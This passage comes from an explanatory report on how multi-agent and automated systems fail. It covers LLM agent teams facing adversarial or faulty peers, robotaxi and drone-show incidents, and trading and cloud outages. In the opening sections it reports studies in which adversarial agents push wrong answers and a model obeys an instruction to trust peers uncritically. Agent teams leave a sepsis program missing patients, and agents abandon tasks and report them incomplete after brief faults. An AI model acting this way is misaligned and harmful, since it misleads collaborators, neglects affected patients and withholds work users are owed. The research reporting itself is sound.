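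Three misbehaving agents out of seven is more than the 3f + 1 bound allows. The bound applies to agents that can rely only on what other agents tell them, whereas these agents could check a mathematical answer themselves. The method depends on that ability, and an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own wrong one. The adversaries were also fairly crude and did not try to write persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

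The four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. Ignoring their peers would therefore have been the best fallback, and would have needed one model call per agent instead of 13 for the six rounds. Discussion helped weaker agents more. In a test with small open models, it raised the weaker honest agents' accuracy on mathematics from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent, depending on the network.

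Huang and colleagues tried two simpler defences. They told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. In a three-agent programming team, a faulty agent reduced the success rate from 76.2 to 43.3 per cent, and the two defences together raised it to 75.0 per cent. The inspector reads every message, though, so a faulty inspector would leave the team vulnerable. Errors by agents near the top of the hierarchy are particularly harmful. In two of the systems, a faulty agent that assigned work did more damage than a faulty one that carried it out.

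When Jia and colleagues told agents to trust their peers without checking, the one-way pipeline lost all its successes. In the system with a critic, DeepSeek-V3 kept 70.6 per cent of its successes, while the stronger GPT-5 kept only 6.3 per cent. Jia and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-5 following the harmful instruction more strictly. GPT-5 did better when the fault was a false statement in a message, because it compared the statement with the original task. In the one-way pipeline, it kept 45 per cent of its successes, compared with 23 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

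### Problems that every agent leaves to the others

A team can also fail when all its messages arrive and all its members are willing to cooperate. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason by comparing single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

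In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 1 to 5 points for the two least capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

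The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer worked on one part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program and discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

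This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The labels also came from a language model that had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most effective change was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score 32 points above the ordinary team's.

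Srinivasan and colleagues' result matters for link loss, although they did not interfere with any messages. If a report arrives with a part missing, someone has to notice and ask for it. In a team without clear responsibility, the verifier may assume the worker left it out on purpose, and the worker may assume the verifier would ask. Putting one agent in charge of incomplete evidence should help, but that agent can lose its own link, so the team would also need to know who takes over. None of these experiments tested such a handover.

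### Tests on stronger models

Single agents cope much better with a failed tool than Zhou and colleagues' teams did with a failed message. In *ReliabilityBench*, Aayush Gupta (2026) ran 1,280 tests of single agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with tasks such as booking meetings and flights. Some tests included only one kind of fault, with 80 runs for each kind. The agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses and 75 with rate limits, which temporarily block an agent that has made too many requests. These differences are too small to rank the faults.

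The faults were also mild, affecting less than a fifth of tool calls, and the agent could usually try again. Zhou and colleagues' website administrators could likewise read another page after losing an observation. The high success rates are therefore a poor guide to how a team would perform after losing its only copy of the evidence.

*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested more recent models, again with tool faults. The agents had to file a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while some of their requests failed. In one set of tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recorded case in which recovery was possible. GPT-4o mini completed 72 of 96 without help and 82 when the system told it which steps had actually been carried out and what to do next.

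Advice could also make an agent give up too early. In the main experiment, one message listed the unfinished steps and ended by telling the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini had a success rate of 57.4 per cent with this message, compared with 65.7 per cent with a neutral reminder that it could continue. In all 20 cases where only the reminded agent succeeded, the fault was a rate limit of one or five seconds, and the advised agent made no further attempt and reported that it could not finish. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar problem in an earlier experiment. Among 215 pairs of runs, advice never helped and turned 17 successes into failures, all during bursts of server errors.

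Giving up is a poor response to a fault that lasts a few seconds. A follower in a platoon has a margin of 0.3 s, so it cannot wait to see whether the link returns, but the agent experiments did not impose such a limit. They measured task success, and a failure meant a wrong answer or an unfinished report. Even the sepsis program worked on stored records and treated no patients. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how agents should check and repeat messages than how quickly they must react.

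Researchers have tested stronger models with tool faults, dishonest peers and unclear responsibilities, but not with the lost and incomplete messages that Zhou and colleagues tested on smaller models. All the teams were fairly small, and most followed a workflow that the researchers had designed. Zhou and colleagues also left out faults in the connection between an agent and the service that runs its model. If all the agents in a team use the same service, an outage would stop the planner, the worker and the verifier at once, along with any agent assigned to handle failures.

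## Incident reports: robotaxi fleets and drone shows

Robotaxi fleets and drone shows, like teams of software agents that share one service, can fail all at once. A robotaxi avoids other traffic with its own sensors, but it relies on its operator's server and on staff who advise it in unclear situations. The drones that crashed in Melbourne in 2023 flew as little as 1.5 m apart without sensors for avoiding one another. Each followed its own timetable of positions, and one ground computer sent commands to all of them. These incidents show what happens when a group loses or overloads a shared hub, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when neighbours lose contact with each other.

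### Wuhan: at least 100 cars stop in traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stop in the road in Wuhan, the service's largest driverless operating area. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer later said that at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

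Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and TechNode reports several rear-end collisions. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into moving traffic, and the longest waits lasted nearly two hours. Police and company staff went from car to car and had everyone out by the early hours of 1 April.

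Some passengers who called for help waited much longer than others. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that one pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and that the passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays an account of another passenger reaching an employee within about 15 seconds. Staff could evidently still take some calls, so the help line may have been overloaded rather than cut off.

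Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The app still showed the trip as active, so the car and the service were in different modes. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". It left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. If this account is right, the car could still drive and may have been waiting for permission or advice.

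### What is confirmed about the cause

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" but called this finding preliminary. The term could cover a failed server, a broken network connection or a defect in the cars' software.

| Statement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped in traffic on 31 March | Police statement | Confirmed |
| At least 100 cars stopped | Traffic officer in a video | An official's estimate |
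| A system failure stopped them | Police statement | Preliminary, with no component named |
| The network failed | Recorded message and customer service, as reported by passengers | Unconfirmed |
| The cars lost contact with the server and made a safety stop | Outside experts and later articles | Inference |

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once suggested a break in communication with the server rather than a fault in the driving software. The timing suggests a shared cause, but cars that run the same software can also fail together. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) later presented the communication break as the established cause without citing an official finding.

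An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By 5 September, according to FintecDaily, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. In August it had updated its terms of service to list network faults and communication failures among the risks that passengers accept.

### The regulators' response

National regulators reacted within weeks. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes an April meeting between three agencies and officials from cities with robotaxis. The agencies told local governments to review their programmes, and China stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News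 reports*, this prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets or expanding to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension.

Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stayed closed for about four months. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reported that by late June the company was operating again in Shenzhen, Chongqing and some other cities, while many of its Wuhan cars stood under covers in car parks. Authorisations resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In early August, passengers in three Wuhan districts could order cars again. FintecDaily describes this as a limited restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the busy centre.

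Limiting the area reduces the harm another mass stop could do, because fewer cars would stop on fast or crowded roads. It does not make such a stop less likely if all the cars still depend on the same server.

### San Francisco: too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

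Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from an employee, who can advise the car but does not drive it.

Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But requests for confirmation rose sharply and staff fell behind. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets, where the delay had the same effect on them as a lost link.

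Each request was cautious, but the total number of requests caused the trouble. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every 100 minutes on average, and staff can answer 20 requests a minute. About 10 requests arrive each minute, and if the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600.

A power cut makes the cars ask at the same time. If each moving car now asks once every 20 minutes, the fleet initially sends 50 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, about 240 cars are waiting. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, when

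moving cars × (1/20 request a minute) = 20 answers a minute.

This leaves 400 cars moving and 600 stopped for half an hour each while they wait for an answer. The table shows how different measures would change that result. The numbers are illustrative because Waymo's account does not include the number of requests, staff or delayed cars.

| Measure | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
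| None | 600 of 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| Halve the requests from each car | 200 of 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Double the number of staff | 200 of 1,000 | 5 minutes |
| Take half the cars off the road early | 100 of 500 | 5 minutes |

The real situation can be worse, because a stopped car blocks others, which may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could be advising a car that cannot move until another one does.

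### Did the cars also lose their link?

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and experts quoted by Axios suspected that cars had lost contact with Waymo's staff. Smith considered this possibility too, but he also suggested that staff might have sent advice and the cars rejected every suggested move as unsafe. He later added Waymo's account of the backlog to his commentary.

That account mentions delayed responses but no lost connections. Waymo also told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. The company told Fortune that most passengers completed their trips first. The link must therefore have worked for many cars at least part of the time, but some cars may still have lost it. Tow-truck operators told Axios they spent hours removing Waymo cars.

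### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, work more closely with the city and update its training for police and fire crews.

The first change should reduce the number of requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and was now adapting them to its current size. Whether cars can safely do without them depends on how often staff had been correcting wrong decisions, and Waymo did not give that figure in its account.

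Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. In the illustrative example, removing 600 cars before the queue formed would have prevented it. Cars are harder to take off the road once they are stuck.

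Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the failure should have been obvious in advance, because California often loses power. Koopman recommended disaster drills with city officials and warned that an earthquake could leave many more cars blocking the roads. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that Waymo cars had blocked some emergency vehicles in December and that he had called the company's chief executive to have the cars removed.

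Smith questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. He argues that the industry needs a minimum standard for what counts as one. He suggests a car that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not may belong in a lower category of automation, because it depends on someone else to finish the manoeuvre.

### Cruise: losing the server and the means of recovery

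In July 2022, Wired reported, based on internal messages, that nearly 60 robotaxis in San Francisco had stopped over about 90 minutes on 28 June after losing contact with a company server. The cars were operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Wired also described an outage on 18 May in which Cruise lost contact with its whole fleet for almost 20 minutes.

Among the robotaxi incidents, these come closest to a pure loss of the hub. In the May outage, the same fault stopped the cars and prevented staff from seeing where they were or using the remote system to move them aside. More staff could have shortened the queue in December 2025, but would not have helped in May. The evidence is weaker than a published investigation because it comes from internal documents described by one news outlet.

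### Melbourne: the wind came first

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The ground computer had lost contact with almost 400 drones, so the accident could easily pass for a case of link loss. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed a different order of events from screen recordings, flight logs and security cameras. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* gives these times:

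| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:17 | The last wind reading on the ground was 7 m/s. The drones' limit was 8 m/s. |
| 18:30:15 | The pilot started the show. |
| 18:30:25 | The wind measured by the drones reached 8 m/s. |
| 18:30:35 | The wind reached 9.9 m/s, and 85 drones showed errors. |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm began to move towards the show area. |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot saw drones at the top falling into others. |
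| 18:31:48 | A command to hold position reached all the connected drones. |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones. |

As the swarm moved out over the water, the wind rose to 18.5 m/s, more than twice the limit. The drones ran their motors at full power and tilted by up to 53 degrees but could not stay in place. At the peak, 397 drones reported being out of position. The connections failed about two minutes after the wind first exceeded the limit and about a minute after the pilot saw drones colliding.

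Some drones may have lost contact because they had reached the water. The ATSB also found no sign of false satellite signals or of an outsider sending commands.

### Which fallbacks the drones used

The ATSB's summary attributes the descent of most drones partly to automatic failsafes, but its more detailed data support a different explanation for many of them. When contact ended, most drones still showed that they were holding position, as the pilot had ordered. The manufacturer concluded that the drones sank because their motors could not produce enough lift to hold position in such a wind.

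Other drones did switch modes, with some trying to return to the launch site and others, mainly those with autopilot failures, trying to land where they were. At least 11 crossed the geofence, the programmed boundary of the flying area. A drone that crosses it turns back automatically, and its motors shut down if it stays outside. Seven drones were still trying to perform the show after most of the others had disconnected, so the swarm was in several modes at once.

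The available fallbacks all had limits. The drones did not have enough power to hold position. According to the ATSB, sending the whole swarm back to the launch site would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones could not avoid one another. A return was therefore preferred only for single drones or small groups.

The pilot's emergency procedure was also designed for only a few drones failing at a time. When a drone's autopilot failed, the pilot had to send it home and, if that didn't work, fly it back by hand. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at once, but this time there were up to ten. As with Waymo's staff, a procedure that worked for individual faults became unmanageable when many happened together.

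The command to hold position came 73 seconds after the displayed wind speed had passed the limit. Neither pilot knew that the display existed, and the software gave no alarm. The pilot in command told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen it. The loss of the link did not start the accident, but it removed the last chance to intervene. After contact was lost, the copilot asked whether the drones could land, but the pilot could no longer select them to send the command.

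### Sydney: an unfinished investigation

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones crashed during a show at Cockle Bay in Sydney Harbour. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. Organisers cancelled the remaining shows.

The operator, Skymagic, blamed outside interference. In a statement quoted by LBC (2026), the company said some drones made failsafe landings because of "compromised positional accuracy". Radio interference could disrupt satellite positioning, the link to the ground or both. These faults need different fallbacks, because a drone that has lost only its link can still navigate home.

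The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and classified the accident under both terrain collisions and data links. The data-link category indicates a suspected problem, not an established cause. In late May the bureau was still collecting evidence and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

### Is stopping safer than carrying on?

The robotaxis and many of the drones responded to trouble by stopping or landing. This is often reasonable for a single vehicle, since one robotaxi waiting at a junction delays some traffic and one drone landing in a closed harbour endangers nobody. When a fleet does the same, the stopped cars block one another and the emergency services, and drones come down wherever they are.

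On a fast road, even one stopped car is dangerous. A driver approaching at 25 m/s who takes 1.2 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 69 m to stop. When a hundred cars stop in traffic, each one creates this danger, and some will be in fast lanes or beyond a bend.

Defenders of these systems reply that continuing to operate could have been worse. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily said the Wuhan stop was probably a deliberate safety response triggered by the cars' self-checks. Waymo also described its confirmation requests as a precaution. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, argued that the Sydney failsafe worked as intended because the drones went into the water instead of hitting people.

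This view has some support. Nobody was hurt in Wuhan or Sydney, and 93 per cent of the drones lost in Sydney fell into the water. A car that has truly lost the ability to drive safely should not continue at speed.

But the absence of injuries is weak evidence that stopping was safe. If 100 cars stop in traffic and nobody is hurt, the true risk of injury could still be as high as 3 per cent per stop, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That bound assumes the risks were independent, but the stops all happened on one evening in one city. In Sydney, Skymagic maintained that spectators had never been in danger, while a witness told GB News that drones had fallen within metres of people (*Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*).

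Investigators would need to know what each vehicle could still do to compare stopping with carrying on. In Wuhan, they could check the cars' logs to see whether the sensors and driving software still worked when the cars stopped. If so, the cars could have tried to reach the roadside on their own, which Zhu considers the better response. The 7,000 crossings in San Francisco show that Waymo's cars could usually handle dark signals, but not how often they did so without asking for help.

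A whole fleet may also have trouble pulling over at once, because an elevated road may have no hard shoulder and a crowded street may have no free space. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, have therefore called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed staff and the crews who retrieve stopped cars. Those crews can become another bottleneck. Ten crews that each need 20 minutes per car can clear 100 stopped cars in a little over three hours, but they would need more than a day to clear 1,000.

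## Incident reports: trading systems and cloud services

A trading program or a database can stop without blocking a road, so stopping usually does less harm than it would with a robotaxi, though it can still harm others who depend on the program. Continuing with wrong or outdated information is also risky, because software can make thousands of trades or database changes before anyone notices, and these remain after the link returns.

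### The flash crash: when every buyer steps back

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

At 2.32 p.m., a fund began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set its program to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts but soon began selling them back and forth to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised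 the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

The fall spread to individual shares. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether to resume without knowing if the prices were real or the result of a data error, and delays in some price feeds made this hard to check. Exchanges might also cancel some trades afterwards, so a firm that had bought shares and sold futures to balance the risk could be left with only the futures sale. Some firms offered to trade fewer shares or at worse prices, and others withdrew completely.

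Each withdrawal was prudent, because a market maker that relies on wrong prices can lose money on every trade, and when a single firm leaves, the others usually fill the gap. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 500 shares of the same company, the first at $40.00, the next at $39.99 and so on down to $39.91. Someone who sells 1,000 shares gets at least $39.99 for each. If one market maker withdraws, the seller still gets at least $39.98. But if only the one offering $39.91 stays, it buys 500 shares, and the other 500 go to the next bid, however low it is.

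Market makers always had to keep some quote in place, so many posted placeholder prices at which they never expected to trade. On 6 May 2010, the next available bid was sometimes one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level minutes earlier.

Withdrawal explains the crash in shares better than the fall in futures. *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading records, found that high-frequency traders had behaved much as they had on the three previous days, trading a lot but holding few contracts at a time. More than 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers in a June 2010 survey had blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". Other traders eventually bought what the fund was selling, but only at a much lower price. A group can therefore run out of capacity even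 if none of its members switches to a fallback, because they can all reach their limits at the same time.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified on 11 May that futures and share prices had moved almost in step until the pause. Futures stopped falling when the pause began, and they reached their low before shares did. After trading resumed, futures prices rose, even though the fund's program was still selling.

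A trading pause stops sellers as well as market makers. If only the market makers withdraw, sell orders keep arriving and use up the few remaining bids. During a pause, no trade can push the price down further, and buyers have time to enter new orders.

The comparison between futures and shares is good evidence, since the two markets were closely linked and only one had paused. But it covers a single event, and the exchange had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked. Futures might also have been about to recover without the pause.

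The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that US shares now have. Each share has a band around its recent price. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, a 15-second wait begins. If nobody accepts or cancels the quote in that time, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The wait filters out brief disturbances, much as a car's timeout does.

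### Nasdaq: stopping everyone together

On 22 August 2013, the market for Nasdaq-listed shares lost its common source of prices, the securities information processor, which combines quotes and trades from every exchange into one feed. According to a comment letter by Angel, an academic who also sat on the boards of two competing exchanges, the feed failed at 12.03 p.m. and Nasdaq then ordered a regulatory halt, which stops trading in the affected shares on all exchanges.

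Nasdaq's preliminary review traced the failure partly to another exchange, NYSE Arca. IR Magazine's *NASDAQ trading outage caused by ‘unprecedented events’* (2013) reports that Arca repeatedly connected and disconnected, and that incorrect quotes added to the load. Message traffic rose to 26 times its normal level. The surge exposed a flaw in the processor's software, and other flaws prevented a switch to the backup.

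Reconnecting is a sensible response to a lost link, but repeated attempts can overload the hub that everyone else uses. A person familiar with the views of the New York Stock Exchange, whose parent company owned Arca, argued in Fox Business' *Nasdaq* that Nasdaq should have been able to limit the incoming traffic. Nasdaq said in a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Nasdaq on Tech Glitches* (2013) that only some of the problems had been within its control. Both accounts can be true, because a limit would have protected the feed wherever the traffic came from.

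Without the feed, each exchange still had its own quotes, but many investors could no longer see which exchange had the best price. The market resembled a partitioned network whose parts all still worked. Firms that bought data directly from each exchange could have kept trading with a large advantage. The halt removed that advantage and prevented a gradual withdrawal like the one in 2010.

Exchanges can halt trading across a market without solving the two generals problem because they enforce the halt themselves. A trading program that misses the announcement can keep sending orders, but the exchanges will not execute them, just as a database rejects requests with outdated fencing numbers.

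Compliance Week reports that the data feed was working again within 30 minutes of the halt, but trading stayed closed for about three hours and resumed only 35 minutes before the end of the day. Nasdaq used the extra time to consult traders and test ways of reopening. Angel thought Nasdaq was right to take this time, though he also called for better communication during outages. If trading had resumed while many firms were still unsure of the data, those firms might have stayed away, and the market would again have had too few buyers and sellers.

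### Knight Capital: a router that kept ordering

Market makers that doubt their data can stop trading, but a program that does not detect its own error will keep trading. On 1 August 2012, a fault of this kind cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

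Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each, and it should then stop. An old function called Power Peg had counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

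In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a marker in customers' orders that had switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the marker switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

That server sent orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the exchanges had filled the customers' orders, but it did not pass this to the router. The effect was the same as if every confirmation had been lost and the router's fallback was to keep ordering. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

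Resending was safe in Zhou and colleagues' tests with language-model agents because the receiver ignored duplicates. An exchange cannot ignore a second order for 100 shares just because it looks like the first, since the customer may want 200. The sender therefore has to keep count of the orders it has sent.

The faulty server was a misbehaving peer that was hard for others to detect. Its orders had the right format and came from a genuine member of the market, so digital signatures would not have exposed it. Each order could have been legitimate, and only the total was absurd. The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight could have done this without knowing about Power Peg.

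Knight's trades also affected other traders, some of whom got better prices than they otherwise would have and some worse. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

### Why the attempted fix spread the fault

Knight's staff had no written procedure for such an incident and looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers on which it worked. Going back to the last working version is often a good fallback, but the incoming orders still carried the reused marker, which now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

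Before this change, only one of the eight servers was faulty, so a vote among them could have overruled it. The earlier version of the software was safe only with the earlier kind of order, so after the change all eight servers had the same fault and a vote could not have helped.

Starting at 8.01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Someone could have investigated before the market opened at 9.30 a.m., but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

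The unwanted shares accumulated in a Knight account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block new orders. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. The monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's other trading programs shut down automatically when they reached their limits.

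Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller incident in October 2011. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one trading desk continued to set prices from the test data on Monday morning. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade. The SEC criticised the response as too narrow because Knight did not check whether other systems could also act on outdated data or send wrong orders.

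Disconnecting the router would have delayed some customers' orders. If the loss grew evenly, each minute of delay cost Knight about $10 million, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which it later sold the shares. Knight also paid $12 million to settle with the SEC (SEC, 2013).

### GitHub: a 43-second break and a day of repair

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, lost one network connection for 43 seconds on 21 October 2018. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains how this led to 24 hours and 11 minutes of reduced service.

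GitHub stored information such as comments and user accounts in databases on both coasts of the United States. For each database, one server, the primary, accepted all changes (writes) and sent them to its copies. The primaries were in an East Coast data centre. Orchestrator, a program that ran in several places, could choose a new primary if the old one seemed to have failed and a majority of Orchestrator's servers agreed.

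Maintenance work cut off the East Coast data centre at 22.52 UTC. The Orchestrator servers on the West Coast and in a separate East Coast cloud could still reach each other and formed a majority. They began to make West Coast servers the new primaries. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications sent their writes to the new primaries.

The majority vote worked as designed, since only one side could choose new primaries. But the East Coast servers had already accepted several seconds of writes that had not reached the West. Each coast now had changes that the other lacked. For example, if a user had closed a problem report just before the switch and only the East Coast servers had recorded it, the West Coast copy would have shown the report as open, and another user might have changed it there.

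In terms of the CAP theorem, GitHub had given up consistency to keep accepting writes. A lease would have forced the old primary to stop accepting writes before a new one took over. Even with a lease, the last writes before the break could have been missing in the West unless the primary had waited for the West to confirm each one before accepting it. That would have slowed every write, even when the network was working.

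### Why GitHub could not simply switch back

Engineers took about ten minutes to find that many databases were in an unexpected state. By the time they were planning the repair, the West Coast databases had accepted more than half an hour of new data. Switching straight back would have put that data at risk, but staying in the West would have left the applications in the East too far from their databases. If a round trip across the country takes 60 ms, a page that makes 20 database requests one after another takes 1.2 s longer.

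GitHub decided to protect the data and accept a slower recovery. It restored the East Coast databases from backups, which took hours because some held several terabytes, and then copied the newer changes from the West. At 06.51 UTC it expected to need another two hours, but the work took more than nine. As people in Europe and then America started work, new writes arrived while the copies were still catching up. Users sometimes saw data that were hours old.

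GitHub had also paused some services to prevent further inconsistencies. By the time the databases were restored, more than five million notifications to other systems and 80,000 website updates had built up. About 200,000 of the notifications had passed their expiry time, and the software discarded them before engineers extended the limit.

Few writes caused all this. One of the busiest databases had 954 writes on the East Coast that were missing on the West Coast. GitHub lost no user data, but a week later its staff were still working out which changes they could merge automatically and which they had to discuss with users.

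If Orchestrator had waited one minute before choosing new primaries, the 43-second break would have ended first, and GitHub would have lost the ability to save changes for less than a minute. If the data centre had been destroyed, the wait would have lengthened the outage by one minute. If every short break led to a day of repair and every minute of disruption were equally harmful, waiting would be better unless the loss of a data centre were more than about 1,450 times as common as a short break. Even if a minute of reduced service were only a tenth as harmful as a minute of complete outage, the ratio would have to exceed about 145.

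GitHub instead stopped Orchestrator from moving a primary to another region. Automatic switching within a region could continue, because the applications would stay close to their data. But if a whole region fails, people have to decide when to switch, which will usually take longer than a minute.

### Amazon: an old plan replaces a new one

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, lost contact with one of its own databases without any network connection breaking. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a fault in the software that maintains address records, which translate a service's name into the numerical addresses of its computers. Without these records, programs cannot find the service, even if it is working.

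One program regularly made a new plan for these records. Three separate processes, in different groups of data centres, put the plans into effect, so that updates could continue if one process failed. Late on 19 October, two of them got out of step:

1. The first process checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it. It then had to retry several updates and fell far behind.
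2. Meanwhile, the planning program made many newer plans, and the second process quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first process reached the main address of DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia, and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had become outdated during the delay.
4. The second process started its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that the first had just applied.
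5. The address record was now empty. The deletion also left the system in a state in which none of the processes could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Kleppmann's program that pauses and then acts on an expired lease fails in the same way. Fencing would have helped if the system that stored the address records had compared plan numbers at each change and rejected the older plan. AWS did make each change in one indivisible step, but this only prevented two plans from mixing, not an old plan from replacing a newer one.

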